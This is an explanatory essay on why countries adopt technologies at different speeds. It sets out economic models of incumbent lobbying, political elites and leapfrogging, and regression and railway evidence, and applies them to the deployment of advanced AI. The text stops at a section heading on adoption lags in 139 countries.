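# Which countries will deploy advanced AI fastest, and why incumbents matter

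## What does it mean for a country to adopt a technology quickly?

Technology diffusion is the spread of a new technology from its inventors to the people, firms and governments that use it. Its speed varies widely. According to *How do new technologies diffuse?*, a chapter from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, the telegraph took almost fifty years on average to reach a country, while ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, had users in virtually every country within days. After a technology arrives, some countries use it everywhere, while others have only a few examples of it for decades.

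Economists usually attribute differences in how quickly countries adopt a technology to income, schooling and infrastructure. Another explanation is that powerful incumbents can hold a new technology back, so countries where incumbents are weak adopt it first. An incumbent is a firm, group of workers, profession or state body that gains from the existing way of doing things and would lose from a new one. This explanation matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because the countries that first hand serious work to AI systems need not be the ones that build them, or the richest ones. Testing it requires a careful definition of "quickly", which can mean several different things.

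### The S-shaped curve

In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches traced the spread of hybrid corn, a newly bred seed, across the United States. The share of corn land under the new seed rose slowly for some years, then fast, then levelled off, so that a graph of it looks like a stretched letter S. Economists have since fitted the same shape to many other technologies, usually with the logistic formula:

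share of adopters at time t = C / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here C is the ceiling at which adoption levels off, b sets how fast adoption rises toward it, and a shifts the curve earlier or later. Adoption grows fastest at t = −a/b, when it reaches half its ceiling. A country can therefore lag because adoption starts late, rises slowly, or levels off at a low ceiling, and these causes are hard to tell apart in the early years.

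Adoption can start slowly even when no one resists it. People wait to see how their neighbours fare, some firms face higher switching costs than others, and many adopters copy what the pioneers chose. So a long flat stretch at the start of the curve is not, by itself, evidence that incumbents slowed adoption.

The S-curve's second weakness is that it counts adopters and ignores how much each of them uses the technology. A company where one clerk has a computer counts the same as a company where everybody has one. *Technology Diffusion*, a handbook survey by the economists Comin and Mestieri (2014), describes a check on 3,921 pairs of technology and country, using measures that include the amount of use. The logistic curve fitted badly in 53 per cent of them. In Tanzania, for instance, cars per head fell because the population grew faster than the stock of cars, and an S-curve doesn't allow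 for a decline.

### Arriving late and using little

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) plots the amount of a technology that each country uses, divided by its gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything the economy produces), on a logarithmic scale. The countries' curves look like one common curve shifted sideways and downwards by different amounts.

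The sideways push is the adoption lag, the years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country. The downward push reflects intensity of use: how much a country uses a technology once it has arrived, compared with a reference group of countries. Comin and Mestieri's reference group is seventeen rich economies, mostly Western European ones plus the United States, Japan and a few others. In simplified form their curve is:

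log of use = L + g·t + b·ln(t − τ − D)

The year of invention is τ, the adoption lag is D, and L is the country's own level, which is used to calculate intensity. (The full version also adjusts for the size and productivity of the economy.) Researchers can estimate D without a record of a country's first telephone, because the last term rises steeply just after a technology arrives and then flattens. If two otherwise identical countries have curves that flatten at different rates, the one flattening faster must have started more recently. This only works when the data reach back to the early years. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper behind the WIPO chapter, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo got estimates they considered plausible and precise for 57 per cent of their pairs of country and technology, and they accepted arrival dates up to ten years before the invention as plausible.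 An adoption lag for a single country is best read as a rough figure.

The delay before a technology arrives and the gap in how much it is used can move in opposite directions. Comin and Mestieri (2014), in *If Technology has Arrived Everywhere, why Has Income Diverged?*, an earlier version of the 2017 paper, compared steam and motor ships in Britain and Indonesia with computers in the United States and Vietnam. Ships reached Indonesia 131 years after Britain, while computers reached Vietnam only 11 years after the United States. Yet the gap in use was 0.9 for ships and 1.6 for computers on a natural-log scale, which means that Indonesia used about two-fifths as much shipping as Britain, relative to GDP, and Vietnam used about one-fifth as much computing as the United States.

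In Comin and Mestieri's model, a country may use a technology at low intensity because interest groups capture the political system and limit the technology, or because the country lacks complements, such as roads for lorries or credit to buy them. Comin and Mestieri take no position on which cause matters more. Low use alone therefore cannot show whether incumbents or missing complements are responsible.

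### Counting the lag in years

A simpler measure is the usage lag, a single number that gives how many years earlier the United States had the level of use that a country has now. *World Technology Usage Lags* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) calculates it for ten technologies. In 1994, Vietnam reached the level of personal computer use that the United States had in 1980, so its usage lag that year was 14 years.

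That example comes from Fink and colleagues, who describe it as computers per head, but the graph they take it from shows computers divided by GDP. Vietnam's income per head in 1994 was a small fraction of America's in 1980, so counting computers per head would put Vietnam more than 14 years behind. A clearer example is Uruguay, which in 1990 produced as much electricity per head as the United States had in 1949, a lag of 41 years.

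The usage lag is measured in years, so it can be compared across technologies such as electricity and telephones, and it requires a long run of data only for the United States. One drawback is that it combines late arrival with low use, as in Vietnam's 14-year lag. Another is that it works poorly for countries that are far behind the United States or ahead of it. The American series for personal computers per head begins in 1981, and in the early 2000s about a third of countries were still below that starting level, so their lag is known only to be more than two decades. Comin and colleagues found that 28 of 145 countries had more mobile phones per head than the United States in 2000, which makes their lag negative.

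### Inventing AI, reaching it, using it, deploying it

The adoption lag for generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, is close to zero almost everywhere, because almost anyone with an internet connection could try ChatGPT in its first week. The lag is therefore of little use for ranking countries. Countries differ more in what happens after first use, and there are four things to distinguish.

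Inventing AI means training the leading models, which takes a concentration of researchers, capital and specialised chips that few countries have. Access to AI requires internet connections, devices, and either a supplier willing to serve the country or an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. AI use means that people or firms use AI tools at all. Microsoft (2026), whose rankings are among the most cited, measures it as the share of people who used a generative AI product during a given period, so one question typed into a chatbot counts as much as a working day spent with one. Deploying advanced AI means giving highly capable systems real tasks and the authority to act in an economy or a state, for example to approve loans, prescribe drugs or run part of a tax office.

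A country can lead at one of these stages without leading at the next. The United States leads in AI infrastructure and in building the most capable models, but it ranked 24th in AI use at the end of 2025, according to Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025*. Invention requires a few exceptional firms, while use requires a phone, a supported language and a few minutes, and is often free. Deployment requires an organisation to rearrange its work and a legal system that accepts a machine's decisions. A radiologist can ask a chatbot about a scan at home without anyone's permission, but a hospital that wants software to sign off scans in the radiologist's place will usually have to satisfy a regulator, an insurer and the radiologists. Incumbents can obstruct deployment far more than invention or use, so a high ranking in AI use is weak evidence about deployment.

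### Who the incumbents are, and how they can be weak

Incumbents come in three main kinds. Firms that own the old technology have invested in it, as a telephone company has in its copper lines or an electricity company in its power stations. Workers and professionals have spent years training, and some hold a licence that keeps others out. State bodies may lose revenue, staff or control. The economist Mancur Olson focused on producers, whose physical or human capital loses its value when a new technology comes in. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson added political elites, who may fear a railway or a telegraph because it weakens their hold on power, regardless of its effect on the economy.

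An incumbent can be weak because it is small or absent, as the banking lobby is in a country with few bank branches, or because it has little influence on the state despite its size. The effects of the first kind of weakness are hard to isolate because it tends to go with poverty. A country with few telephone lines usually also has few telephone engineers and little credit, and any of these could explain what happens there next. The second kind depends on political institutions and varies a good deal among rich countries. Comin and Mestieri write in their survey that lobbying for protection costs more where courts are effective and the government is democratic and civilian. They say it also costs more where legislators are less independent, because independent legislators face fewer checks when they do a lobby a favour.

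Incumbents, whether firms or state bodies, sometimes introduce a new technology themselves instead of resisting it, and their strength may then speed up adoption.

### The hypothesis, its rival and four predictions

The hypothesis is that, other things equal, a technology arrives sooner and is used more in countries where the incumbents it threatens are weak, in either sense. Strong incumbents slow its adoption by obtaining barriers, meaning laws, licences, taxes, standards or refusals that make the new technology more expensive or illegal to use.

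The main rival explanation is that income, skills and infrastructure determine how quickly a country adopts a technology, and much evidence supports it. Comin and colleagues found that, for every technology they examined, countries further behind in income tended to be further behind in usage. Countries far behind in one technology also tended to be far behind in others, even decades later, as with electricity in 1950 and personal computers in 2002. Ireland, Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea were exceptions. They were 36 to 48 years behind in electricity but at most five years behind in computers, and all four had grown rich in between, as we would expect if income matters. Schooling seems to matter separately from income. A study of computer imports in 90 countries, reviewed by Comin and Mestieri, found that imports were about 1 per cent higher for each extra percentage point of the population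 with more than primary education.

The same goes for AI, at least for its use. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found that adoption was fastest where electricity, internet connections and computers were already in place. It also found that the adoption gap widens sharply below a GDP of $20,000 per head. But WIPO notes that India, Brazil, Indonesia, the Philippines and Mexico use generative AI far more than expected for their GDP.

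Both explanations can be true at once, and a poor country with weak banks doesn't test either. Places where they predict different outcomes are more useful. Four predictions of the incumbent hypothesis can be checked.

1. Adoption is faster where there is no predecessor technology, the older technology that does the same job and that the new one would replace. Without it there is no one to object, and a country can leapfrog, adopting the newer technology without first building up the older one. The rival points the other way, because a country that built the old network has engineers, suppliers and paying customers ready for the new one.

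2. Incumbents matter less when the new technology is far better. Suppose a lobby can get a tax or a costly licence imposed on the newcomer. If the old technology is nearly as good, customers stay with it and the lobbying pays. If the new one is vastly superior, customers switch in spite of the tax, and the lobby has wasted its money. So political institutions should affect the spread of technologies with close predecessors more than the spread of those without. Income and schooling give no obvious reason for such a difference. The reasoning is weaker for outright bans, which no margin of superiority gets round legally, although a ban does become more expensive to keep as the forbidden technology improves.

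3. Adoption speeds up after incumbents lose influence, for instance when a state ends a monopoly or a court strikes down a licensing rule. This is the prediction that comes closest to an experiment, since it compares a country with its own recent past. Incomes and schooling change slowly, and a sharp bend in the curve just after a reform is hard to put down to them. The danger is that governments often reform in the middle of a boom or a crisis, or because the new technology is already on its way.

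4. The order of countries changes from one technology to the next. A country may have powerful banks and a feeble telephone company, and should then be slow with mobile payments and quick with mobile phones. If income decides, the same countries should lead every time, except where their incomes have changed places, so the comparison has to allow for income first. Fink and colleagues give a sense of how much room there is. Differences between countries account for about 28 per cent of the variation in adoption lags when taken alone, differences between technologies for 58 per cent, and the two together for 72 per cent. The rest belongs to particular pairings of country and technology. Incumbents that are strong in one industry and weak in the next would show up there, mixed in with errors of measurement.

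## How can incumbents slow a new technology?

A firm that opposes a new technology usually can't stop customers from buying it. It needs help from someone who can, most often the state, and the state needs a reason to help. Economists have built several models of this process. The models differ on who blocks the technology and what makes blocking fail, so they also differ on which countries should adopt new technology fastest.

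### Buying a barrier

*Lobbies and Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2005) presents the model closest to the incumbent hypothesis. The model has three periods. In period 1, only the old technology exists, and one producer sells it. A rival introduces the new technology at the start of period 2 and learns to make it more cheaply at the start of period 3. The customers are firms that buy whichever technology earns them more. In each period, the legislature decides whether the new technology will face heavy regulation in the next period.

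Four quantities settle what customers do:

- d is how much better the new technology is. At d = 1.2, the same number of units yields 20 per cent more output.
- c is the cost of making one unit, the same for both technologies until period 3.
- τ is the regulatory cost, the amount that heavy regulation adds to each unit of the new technology.
- α, between 0 and 1, reflects how sensitive customers are to price.

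Each producer will cut its price as far as its own cost to win the market. In period 2, then, customers choose the new technology in spite of regulation if

d × (c / (c + τ))^α ≥ 1

When this condition holds, a regulatory barrier gains the old producer nothing. When it fails, customers stay with the old technology as long as the barrier lasts, and the old producer will pay up to one period's profit to have the barrier imposed. Comin and Hobijn assume that by period 3 the new technology is cheap enough to win despite the barrier, because they want to model barriers that delay a technology without stopping it permanently.

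Legislators have their own sum to do. Each period in office is worth b to them. Forcing the regulation through costs them S, which is higher where courts punish bribery and other institutions can check the legislature. It may also cost them their seats, so β is their chance of staying in office after regulating. If they leave the new technology alone, they get 3b over the three periods. If they regulate, they get b + 2βb − S, plus whatever the old producer pays. They will therefore regulate only for a payment of at least

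2b(1 − β) + S

β is low in a democracy, where voters can punish a law that makes them poorer, and close to 1 under a military government.

### A worked example

Let α be 0.5, and let both the unit cost and the regulatory cost be 1, so that regulation doubles the cost of the new technology. If d = 1.5, the left side of the customers' condition is 1.06, and the new technology spreads despite regulation. If d is below about 1.41, regulation stops it from spreading.

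If d = 1.2, the left side is only 0.85, and a barrier would work. The old producer could then charge 1.39, the highest price at which customers don't switch. It would sell 0.13 units and earn about 0.05, which is the most it could offer the legislature.

Now suppose that b = 0.1 and S = 0.01. Legislators who risk their seats, with β = 0.6, need 0.09 and refuse. Legislators who risk nothing, with β = 1, need only 0.01 and accept. Blocking therefore requires two things at once, a close predecessor technology and a state that is cheap to lobby:

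| | d = 1.2 (close predecessor) | d = 1.5 (much better, or no predecessor) |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators risk office (β = 0.6) | Spreads at once | Spreads at once |
| Legislators risk nothing (β = 1) | Delayed to period 3 | Spreads at once |

The delay hurts everyone else. Output in period 2 is 0.36 with the barrier, but would be 0.50 if the market were open.

The table shows why political institutions should matter most for technologies with a close predecessor. Comin and Hobijn then looked for this pattern in data on twenty technologies.

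To slow a new technology, the producer of the old one also needs profits to spend on lobbying. A monopoly, such as a telephone company, is a more dangerous opponent than hundreds of small firms, because competition among them leaves little to lobby with, whatever the politics.

In their first draft, Comin and Hobijn also showed how a delay can become permanent. Regulation in period 2 keeps new producers from entering, so in period 3 there is nobody to lobby for its repeal. The delay is permanent only if the new technology never becomes good enough to win under regulation.

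In the model, incumbents can use only money to gain influence, though real incumbents also offer votes and threaten layoffs. The model also rules out the old producer switching to the new technology, which real firms often do.

### Standing privileges and voters with old skills

Comin and Hobijn's lobby has to secure a barrier when a rival is on the way. *Monopoly Rights* (Prescott and Parente, 1997) begins with a country where the protection already exists. In each industry, a coalition of suppliers, such as a group of workers, has a monopoly on supplying its services to all firms that use a particular production process. Economists had usually estimated that monopoly reduced output by a few per cent at most. In Prescott and Parente's model economy, ending this arrangement could roughly triple output with no more labour or capital, though no country has tested this.

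Here, incumbents mainly keep a country from using a technology well after it has arrived. *The wealth of nations depends on how open they are*, Virginia Postrel's column on the two economists' later book, gives the example of Indian textile mills in the early twentieth century. The mills had looms, but strikes kept them from giving each worker more looms to run, and steep tariffs kept out cheaper foreign cloth. Without the tariffs, customers could have bought that cloth instead, and a coalition can insist on wasteful methods only while customers can't buy elsewhere. On this account, countries open to trade should be the fastest.

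A majority of voters can also block a new technology. *Choosing Not To Grow* (Krusell and Rios-Rull, 1992) models people who live for three periods, and those who spend the first two in one technology become its managers in the third. Managers need young workers, and a new technology draws the young away, so managers and the middle-aged people training to become managers vote for a prohibitive tax on new technologies. The young and the older people who never specialised vote against it. If every generation has size 1 and a fraction φ of each takes the managerial path, the tax gets 2φ votes and the new technology gets 3 − 2φ, so the technology wins as long as φ is below three-quarters.

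That count is approximate because voters also have to guess how today's decision will change tomorrow's vote. In the small example economies that Krusell and Rios-Rull solved in full, the starting mix of skills determined whether a country kept adopting new technologies or stopped for good. Their later published version, *Vested Interests in a Positive Theory of Stagnation and Growth* (1996), instead has long cycles in which innovation resumes only as the incumbents leave the economy.

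Elections therefore have opposite effects in the two models. In Comin and Hobijn's model, voters are customers who suffer from a barrier, so democracy makes barriers harder to impose. In Krusell and Rios-Rull's, voters also have skills, and if enough of them have skills tied to the old technology, they vote for a barrier to the new one. Which model is closer to the truth probably depends on how widely the losses are spread. A few thousand typesetters can't win a national vote, though they may win a strike or a licensing rule.

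In Bridgman, Livshits and MacGee's (2004) model, workers skilled in the old technology lobby the government to ban the better one, and more venal governments give them more protection.

### Elites who fear losing power

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) object to most of this in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*. They argue that a group strong enough to ban a technology should also be strong enough to let it in and tax it. They add that economic losers have rarely stopped a major change. The Luddites, English weavers who resisted mechanisation, failed. Acemoglu and Robinson think the dangerous opponents are those who hold political power and expect to lose it because of the new technology.

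Their model has a monopolist who also controls the state. Suppose again that α is 0.5, and that the monopolist's own factory earns 0.25. A rival three times as productive would yield 0.375 in tax, so a monopolist sure of keeping power would let the rival in. But if letting the rival in halves the monopolist's chance of keeping power, while blocking the rival makes keeping power certain, the expected tax falls to about 0.19. That is less than the factory earns, so the monopolist does better by blocking unless blocking is expensive. The rival would have to be more than four times as productive to get in, or more than twelve times if office also brings the monopolist other income worth 1.

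Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, turn this into a longer game between a ruler and citizens who can replace the ruler at a cost. A new technology raises output, which pleases the citizens, but the upheaval also destroys part of the ruler's advantage over challengers. Suppose that the technology raises output by 10 per cent and that a ruler who refuses it has three times the advantage of one who accepts it:

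| Ruler's advantage after adopting | Chance of survival if the ruler adopts | Chance of survival if the ruler refuses | Ruler's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight (0.05) | 55% | 55% | Adopts |
| Moderate (0.2) | 70% | 100% | Blocks |
| Overwhelming (0.5) | 100% | 100% | Adopts |

In this model, rulers who face strong competition adopt new technology because citizens would punish them for refusing, and rulers whom nobody can remove adopt it because they have nothing to fear from it. Rulers in between block it, because they can survive without progress but might lose power if they allow it. In Comin and Hobijn's account, by contrast, an incumbent lobby does better the less it costs to influence the state.

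Acemoglu and Robinson apply the idea to nineteenth-century Europe. In 1850 Britain had 9,797 km of railway and Germany 5,856 km, but the Russian empire had only 501 km and the Habsburg empire 1,357 km. Landowners ruled in all four places, and industry threatened their rents. In Britain the House of Lords protected landowners' political position, and in Germany landowners allied with the new industrialists. But the Russian and Austrian courts had a narrow base of support, and the Austrian state came to regard railways as carriers of "the dreaded revolution", in the historian Alexander Gerschenkron's words. Russia changed course only after it lost the Crimean War, which fits the model's result that a threat from abroad makes rulers more willing to modernise.

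This reading is persuasive but hard to test. An absolute monarch looks more entrenched than a British duke, so one could easily have put the Tsar in the bottom row of the table. Testing the theory requires a measure of how frightened a ruler is that doesn't rely on what the ruler later blocked. Acemoglu and Robinson themselves call their explanation of the difference between the countries speculative.

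### Too good at the old way

A leading country can be slow to adopt a new technology even if no incumbents lobby against it. *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) models how a lagging country can overtake a leader, which it calls "leapfrogging". In the model, firms learn by doing, and what one firm learns spreads to others in the same country but not abroad. When a new technology arrives, the leader's firms have long experience with the old one but none with the new one.

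Suppose that a new technology is at first only 60 per cent as productive as the old one is in the leading country. Firms there have no reason to switch. But if wages in a lagging country are half as high, its firms can use the new technology to produce at about five-sixths of the leader's cost. The lagging country adopts it, gains experience and may eventually pull ahead. Even a farsighted firm in the leading country wouldn't move first, because it would bear the early losses and its competitors would share the lessons. Brezis and colleagues think something like this kept the eighteenth-century Dutch, who were rich from shipping and banking, out of cotton spinning while the poorer English took it up.

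Experience with an old technology can produce the same pattern as resistance from incumbents, in which heavily invested countries adopt the new technology slowly and newcomers adopt it quickly. If experience is the cause, there should be no record of licences and bans, and the type of government shouldn't matter. The wage argument also applies best to goods that countries trade with each other, so it explains less about why a household gets a telephone late.

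### Why winners rarely pay losers off

Blocking a new technology destroys more profit than it protects, so the old producer and the newcomer should be able to make a deal. In the worked example with d = 1.2, the old producer earns 0.05 with the barrier in place, and the newcomer would earn about 0.076 in an open market. The newcomer could pay the old producer 0.06 not to block entry, and both would be better off.

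A newcomer cannot easily pay the old producer not to buy a barrier, because the old producer buys it in period 1, before the newcomer exists. A rich backer could advance the money, but the firms that entered later would have no reason to repay it. A promise to pay in period 2 would not work either, because by then the old producer has lost its influence over the legislature and the newcomer can break the promise. Comin and Hobijn add that no court will enforce an agreement not to bribe legislators. Shares in the new firm could serve as payment, but its owners could later dilute them.

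Promises from the state have the same weakness. Krusell and Rios-Rull rule out payments to losers partly because governments can't reliably commit to them. A pension for displaced workers depends on future budgets, and the workers' influence over those budgets shrinks as their industry does. A ban on the new technology preserves both the industry and its workers' votes. The problem is worse for rulers, because nobody can guarantee their income after they lose power.

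Two more papers support the view that commitment is the obstacle. *The Political Coase Theorem*, a laboratory experiment by Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas, tested the idea that people who can bargain freely will settle on the efficient policy regardless of who holds power. Participants reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves. *Building Blocks for Barriers to Riches*, a theoretical paper, finds that every efficient arrangement includes the better technology when agreements are fully enforceable, but that the technology may go unused when enforcement is weak and the gains are divided very unequally.

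Compensation should then work best when losers get it up front, or when they keep enough power to collect it. Germany's landowners, for example, lost from industrialisation but kept their political power, which they used to obtain protection for their crops.

### When an incumbent adopts

An incumbent that could block a technology may adopt it instead. A monopolist with no rival has little reason to hurry, since the new product mostly replaces its own sales, which economists call the replacement effect. The threat of a rival gives it more reason to adopt. Suppose a firm earns 10 from the old technology and would earn 12 from the new one, but only 3 if a rival adopted it first. Adopting is worth 2 to the firm if it has no rival and 9 if it does.

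Brezis and colleagues review the theory of when incumbents innovate. Gilbert and Newbery showed in 1982 that if everyone knows what effort will achieve, the established monopolist innovates before its challengers do. Reinganum showed a year later that under uncertainty the monopolist may put in less effort than its challengers and keep collecting its existing profits while they last. This suggests that incumbents will adopt when the threat of entry is close and definite, and when their existing staff, customers or networks are useful for the new technology. An easily obtained barrier to entry removes the threat, and with it much of the reason to adopt. If that is right, a state that is hard to lobby both lets newcomers in and pushes incumbents to adopt.

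### If AI is far better than what it replaces

In Comin and Hobijn's model, if the new technology is enough better than the old one (a large enough d), lobbying is useless everywhere and politics stops explaining which countries are fast. How large d must be depends on the barrier. With the numbers used above, a regulatory cost of 1 can't hold back a technology 1.5 times as good as the old one. Holding back one three times as good takes a cost above 8, and one ten times as good takes a cost above 99. No ordinary tax or licence fee comes near that, but a rule that only a human may sign a prescription works as an infinite cost, so it can hold back a technology however good it is. Comin and Hobijn note that an informal sector, where producers escape the rules, would limit how heavy regulation can get. That limit should hold for AI use, but it is weaker for the deployment of advanced AI, which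 needs legal authority to act.

The coalitions that Prescott and Parente describe wouldn't disappear just because a technology was excellent. A better technology would make it more valuable to scrap the coalitions' rights, but also more valuable to hold them. AI would probably arrive on time but do little, because staffing rules would keep people on work the software already does.

In Krusell and Rios-Rull's model, the oldest managers aren't swayed by how good a new technology is, because it takes two periods of training before it produces anything and they will be gone by then. AI is useful much sooner, which should win over some older voters. But it may also devalue many skills at once, which would enlarge the group that votes against it.

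With advanced AI, the elites Acemoglu and Robinson describe have more to gain from adoption and may face a greater threat to their power. In the basic version of their 2006 model, a ruler never blocks a technology that at least doubles output, however much political advantage it destroys. This is because the model assumes that a ruler who innovates always has at least an even chance of staying in power. If AI gave a ruler's opponents a better than even chance of taking power, or if the ruler drew a large income from office that didn't grow with the economy, the ruler could still gain by blocking AI.

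In Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon's model, lagging countries can overtake the leaders only if the new technology starts out worse than the old methods the leaders have mastered. If AI beats those methods from the start, the leaders adopt it at once and keep their lead. Lagging countries therefore have a chance in work where AI does worse than an experienced organisation until people have spent years learning to use it. Even there, the low wages that help lagging countries in the model would reduce their savings from automating work.

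## What do two centuries of adoption data say about incumbents?

If established producers slow new technologies by lobbying for barriers, political institutions should affect how fast a technology spreads when it has a close predecessor, and have little effect otherwise. Comin and Hobijn tested this on the spread of twenty technologies, from ring spindles (spinning machines) to mobile phones, in 23 rich countries between 1788 and 2001. Nobody has a record of lobbying that covers so many places and years, so they inferred its effect by comparing how much institutions mattered for technologies with and without a close predecessor.

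### Sorting the technologies

Comin and Hobijn searched the historical literature for how each new technology, within about thirty years of its invention, compared with the one before it. Some gaps were enormous. The Bessemer process, the first way to make steel in bulk, produced five tons in half an hour, while the older crucible method took two weeks to make 50 pounds. The telegraph cut the time for sending a page from Chicago to New York from ten days to five minutes. Other gaps were small. By 1893 the fastest steamships were only about 20 per cent faster than the best sailing ships, and in a 1993 Gallup survey, mobile phone users reported being 34 per cent more productive, on average, than with a fixed phone.

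Twelve technologies count as having a close predecessor, including telephones, mobile phones, cars, trucks, aeroplanes and steamships. Seven count as having none: Bessemer steel, electric-arc steel, telegrams, newspapers, passenger railways, personal computers and industrial robots. Railway freight counts as having one only in countries with canals.

Some of these placings are debatable. The telephone is in the first group because it was only about three times as productive as the telegraph, an average of one task it did six times faster and two it did no faster. Yet the personal computer, which cut the cost of typing by only 56 per cent, and robots, which raised productivity in car plants by anything from 30 to 560 per cent, are in the second group because they also made new tasks possible. Radio and television are in the first group, although they made new tasks possible too.

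Scattered producers make poor lobbyists, so a second sorting counts only predecessors that were expensive to set up and therefore had few owners. The Erie Canal cost $7 million, for instance, while a modest American radio station in the early 1920s cost about $50,000, and at least 306 of them opened in under a year. This sorting moves ring spindles, radio and television to the other group, leaving nine technologies that faced a concentrated rival.

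### The test

The regression explains how much a country uses a technology in a given five-year period:

use = T + β₁X + β₂R + β₃(P × R) + error

T is the average for that technology in that period, so the regression compares Portugal's telephones in the 1920s only with other countries' telephones in the same decade. X stands for income per head, school enrolment and electricity production, and R for the country's political institutions. P is 1 if the technology has a close predecessor and 0 if not. An institution's effect is therefore β₂ on a technology without a close predecessor and β₂ + β₃ on a technology with one. Comin and Hobijn attribute the difference, β₃, to lobbying.

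Most of what makes a country good at adopting technology, such as honest government or a skilled workforce, should help both groups, so a hidden factor could produce a false result only if it helped one group more than the other.

Four measures of a country's institutions serve as proxies for the cost of lobbying. Democracy is a score of up to ten from Polity IV, a data set on political regimes. A second variable marks military governments. The independence of the legislature runs from 0, where there is none, to 3, where it can tax, spend and override vetoes. The effectiveness of the courts comes from a business consultancy's ratings for 1980 to 1983, so a single number from those years represents each country's courts as far back as the eighteenth century.

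These are the estimates of β₃ when the regression uses the institutions of five years earlier, which guards against the possibility that technology changed the politics:

| Institution | Predicted sign | Estimate | Estimate with country controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy (per point) | + | 0.13 | 0.05, not significant |
| Military government | − | −1.19 | −0.49, not significant |
| Independent legislature (per point) | − | −0.35 | −0.36 |
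| Effective courts (per point) | + | 0.09 | cannot be estimated |

All four estimates have the predicted sign, and sorting by concentrated predecessors gives similar results. Many of the measures of use are logarithms, and for those an estimate of −1.19 means that use is about 70 per cent lower. That estimate is based on few cases, however, because only about 2 per cent of the observations in the data set fall under military governments. One such government ruled Japan from 1932 to 1945, when telephones spread slowly there.

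### What democracy does

After controlling for income and schooling, democracy by itself is associated with less use of new technology. In the regression with all four institutions, an extra point of democracy lowers use by about 10 per cent for a technology without a close predecessor and raises it by about 2 per cent for a technology with one. So democracy helps only where an incumbent has something to defend, and the net gain there is small.

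Comin and Hobijn consider the negative general effect irrelevant because they need only the difference between technologies with and without a close predecessor for their test. But their model predicts that institutions should have no effect on technologies without one, and the estimate is far from zero. This may be because undemocratic governments had their own reasons to build telegraphs, railways and steelworks, which also serve armies. The difference between the two groups would then owe as much to autocrats' enthusiasm for technologies without a close predecessor as to lobbies' resistance to the others.

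That explanation fits the legislature result less well. An independent legislature is usually considered a sign of good government, yet it slows the adoption of technologies with a close predecessor, as the lobbying model predicts. To explain both results, a hidden factor would have to speed up adoption of these technologies in democracies and slow it where legislatures are strong.

In practice, though, democracy and an independent legislature tend to arrive together. If a country's democracy score rises from 3 to 8 while its legislature goes from a rubber stamp (1) to full independence (3), the estimates imply a gain of 0.65 from democracy and a loss of 0.70 from the legislature, which roughly cancel. These regressions therefore don't show that a country will adopt technology faster by becoming a democracy.

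### How firm are the results?

The regressions use about 2,400 observations from only 23 countries, and a country that is unusual in one period tends to be unusual in the next. Economists allow for this by "clustering", which treats the errors within a country as related. After clustering, the effect of the courts is no longer statistically significant and the effect of the legislature is borderline, but the effects of democracy and military government remain significant.

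The last column of the table shows a stricter check, which removes every lasting difference between countries, including any in how they treat technologies with close predecessors, so only changes within a country over time remain. The effects of democracy and military government fall by half or more and lose significance, though with concentrated predecessors they are significant at the 7 per cent level. The effect of the legislature doesn't change, which makes it the most robust of the four results.

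When Comin and Hobijn let income, schooling and electricity have separate effects on the two groups of technologies, secondary schooling before 1970 mattered much more for those with a close predecessor. Skills can therefore produce the same kind of difference between the groups as lobbying. In this version, the effect of the courts disappears, but the other three effects remain.

The size of the effect is less certain than its sign. In the working paper, Comin and Hobijn say that lobbying accounts for half of the variation in the use of technologies with a predecessor. They get this share by comparing a "dispersion" of 0.46 with a variance of 0.9. That is about right if 0.46 is a variance, but if it is a standard deviation, the variance is 0.21 and the share is about a quarter. In the abstract of the 2009 journal version, they call the effects "quantitatively important" and give no share.

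The fit of the regressions is a reason for caution about either figure. Income, schooling and electricity alone explain 25 per cent of the variation within technologies and periods. The regression with all the institutional terms added explains 24 per cent, on a slightly smaller sample. Institutions may well affect adoption as the model predicts, but data on them hardly improve a forecast that already uses income and schooling.

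The test also provides little evidence on whether workers slow adoption. Robots are the only labour-saving technology among the twenty, and they are in the group without a close predecessor, for which the method assumes that lobbying makes no difference. If trade unions had held robots back in countries where lobbying is easy, the test would have understated the effect of lobbies. It would also miss cases where rulers block a technology because they fear losing power. Since all 23 countries are rich, the test compares countries where incumbents have more or less influence on the state, and can't show what happens where there are no incumbents.

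### Railways in China, Spain and Belgium

Railways illustrate the argument because they faced stronger predecessors in some places than in others. Moving freight by rail cost slightly more than half as much as by canal, while carrying corn 300 miles by rail cost a tenth as much as by ordinary road.

China in the later nineteenth century had navigable waterways and an autocratic government, a combination that should delay railways. According to Comin and Hobijn, junk owners had a stake in water transport, as did officials who profited from the tribute rice shipped by canal. Some opponents of the railways blew up bridges. Builders also failed to get permits, or got them only for poor terrain, and had to use Chinese materials and parts. By the end of the century China had 829 km of track.

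Spain, Portugal and Japan had governments that were nearly as autocratic for all or part of the period, but Comin and Hobijn count them as countries without navigable rivers, a simplification given that boats carried port wine down the Douro. All three governments helped the railways. Spain let builders import equipment free of duty, and Japan guaranteed some companies a return of 8 per cent and built over 60 per cent of the network itself by 1885. Japan reached the length of China's 1899 rail network ten years earlier, Portugal 37 years earlier and Spain 45 years earlier. At the end of the century Spain had 13 times as much track as China on about a nineteenth of the land, so its network was roughly 250 times as dense.

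We can separate the effect of canals from the effect of politics by looking at Belgium. It had more canals than most of Europe, so its boatmen had as much to lose from railways as China's did. But it was also one of the continent's most democratic countries, and it built railways quickly. Switzerland, which was also democratic but had few canals, built them quickly too.

The pattern matches the model's prediction, but a handful of countries is too few to rule out other causes. Belgium, for example, was also an early industrial economy with coal to move and capital to invest. In China, some of the people defending the canals were state officials, who had no need to bribe a legislature, so their resistance fits the theory that rulers block threats to their position at least as well as it fits the lobbying model. China also isn't one of the 23 countries in the regressions, so the case is only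 an illustration.

### Adoption lags in 139 countries

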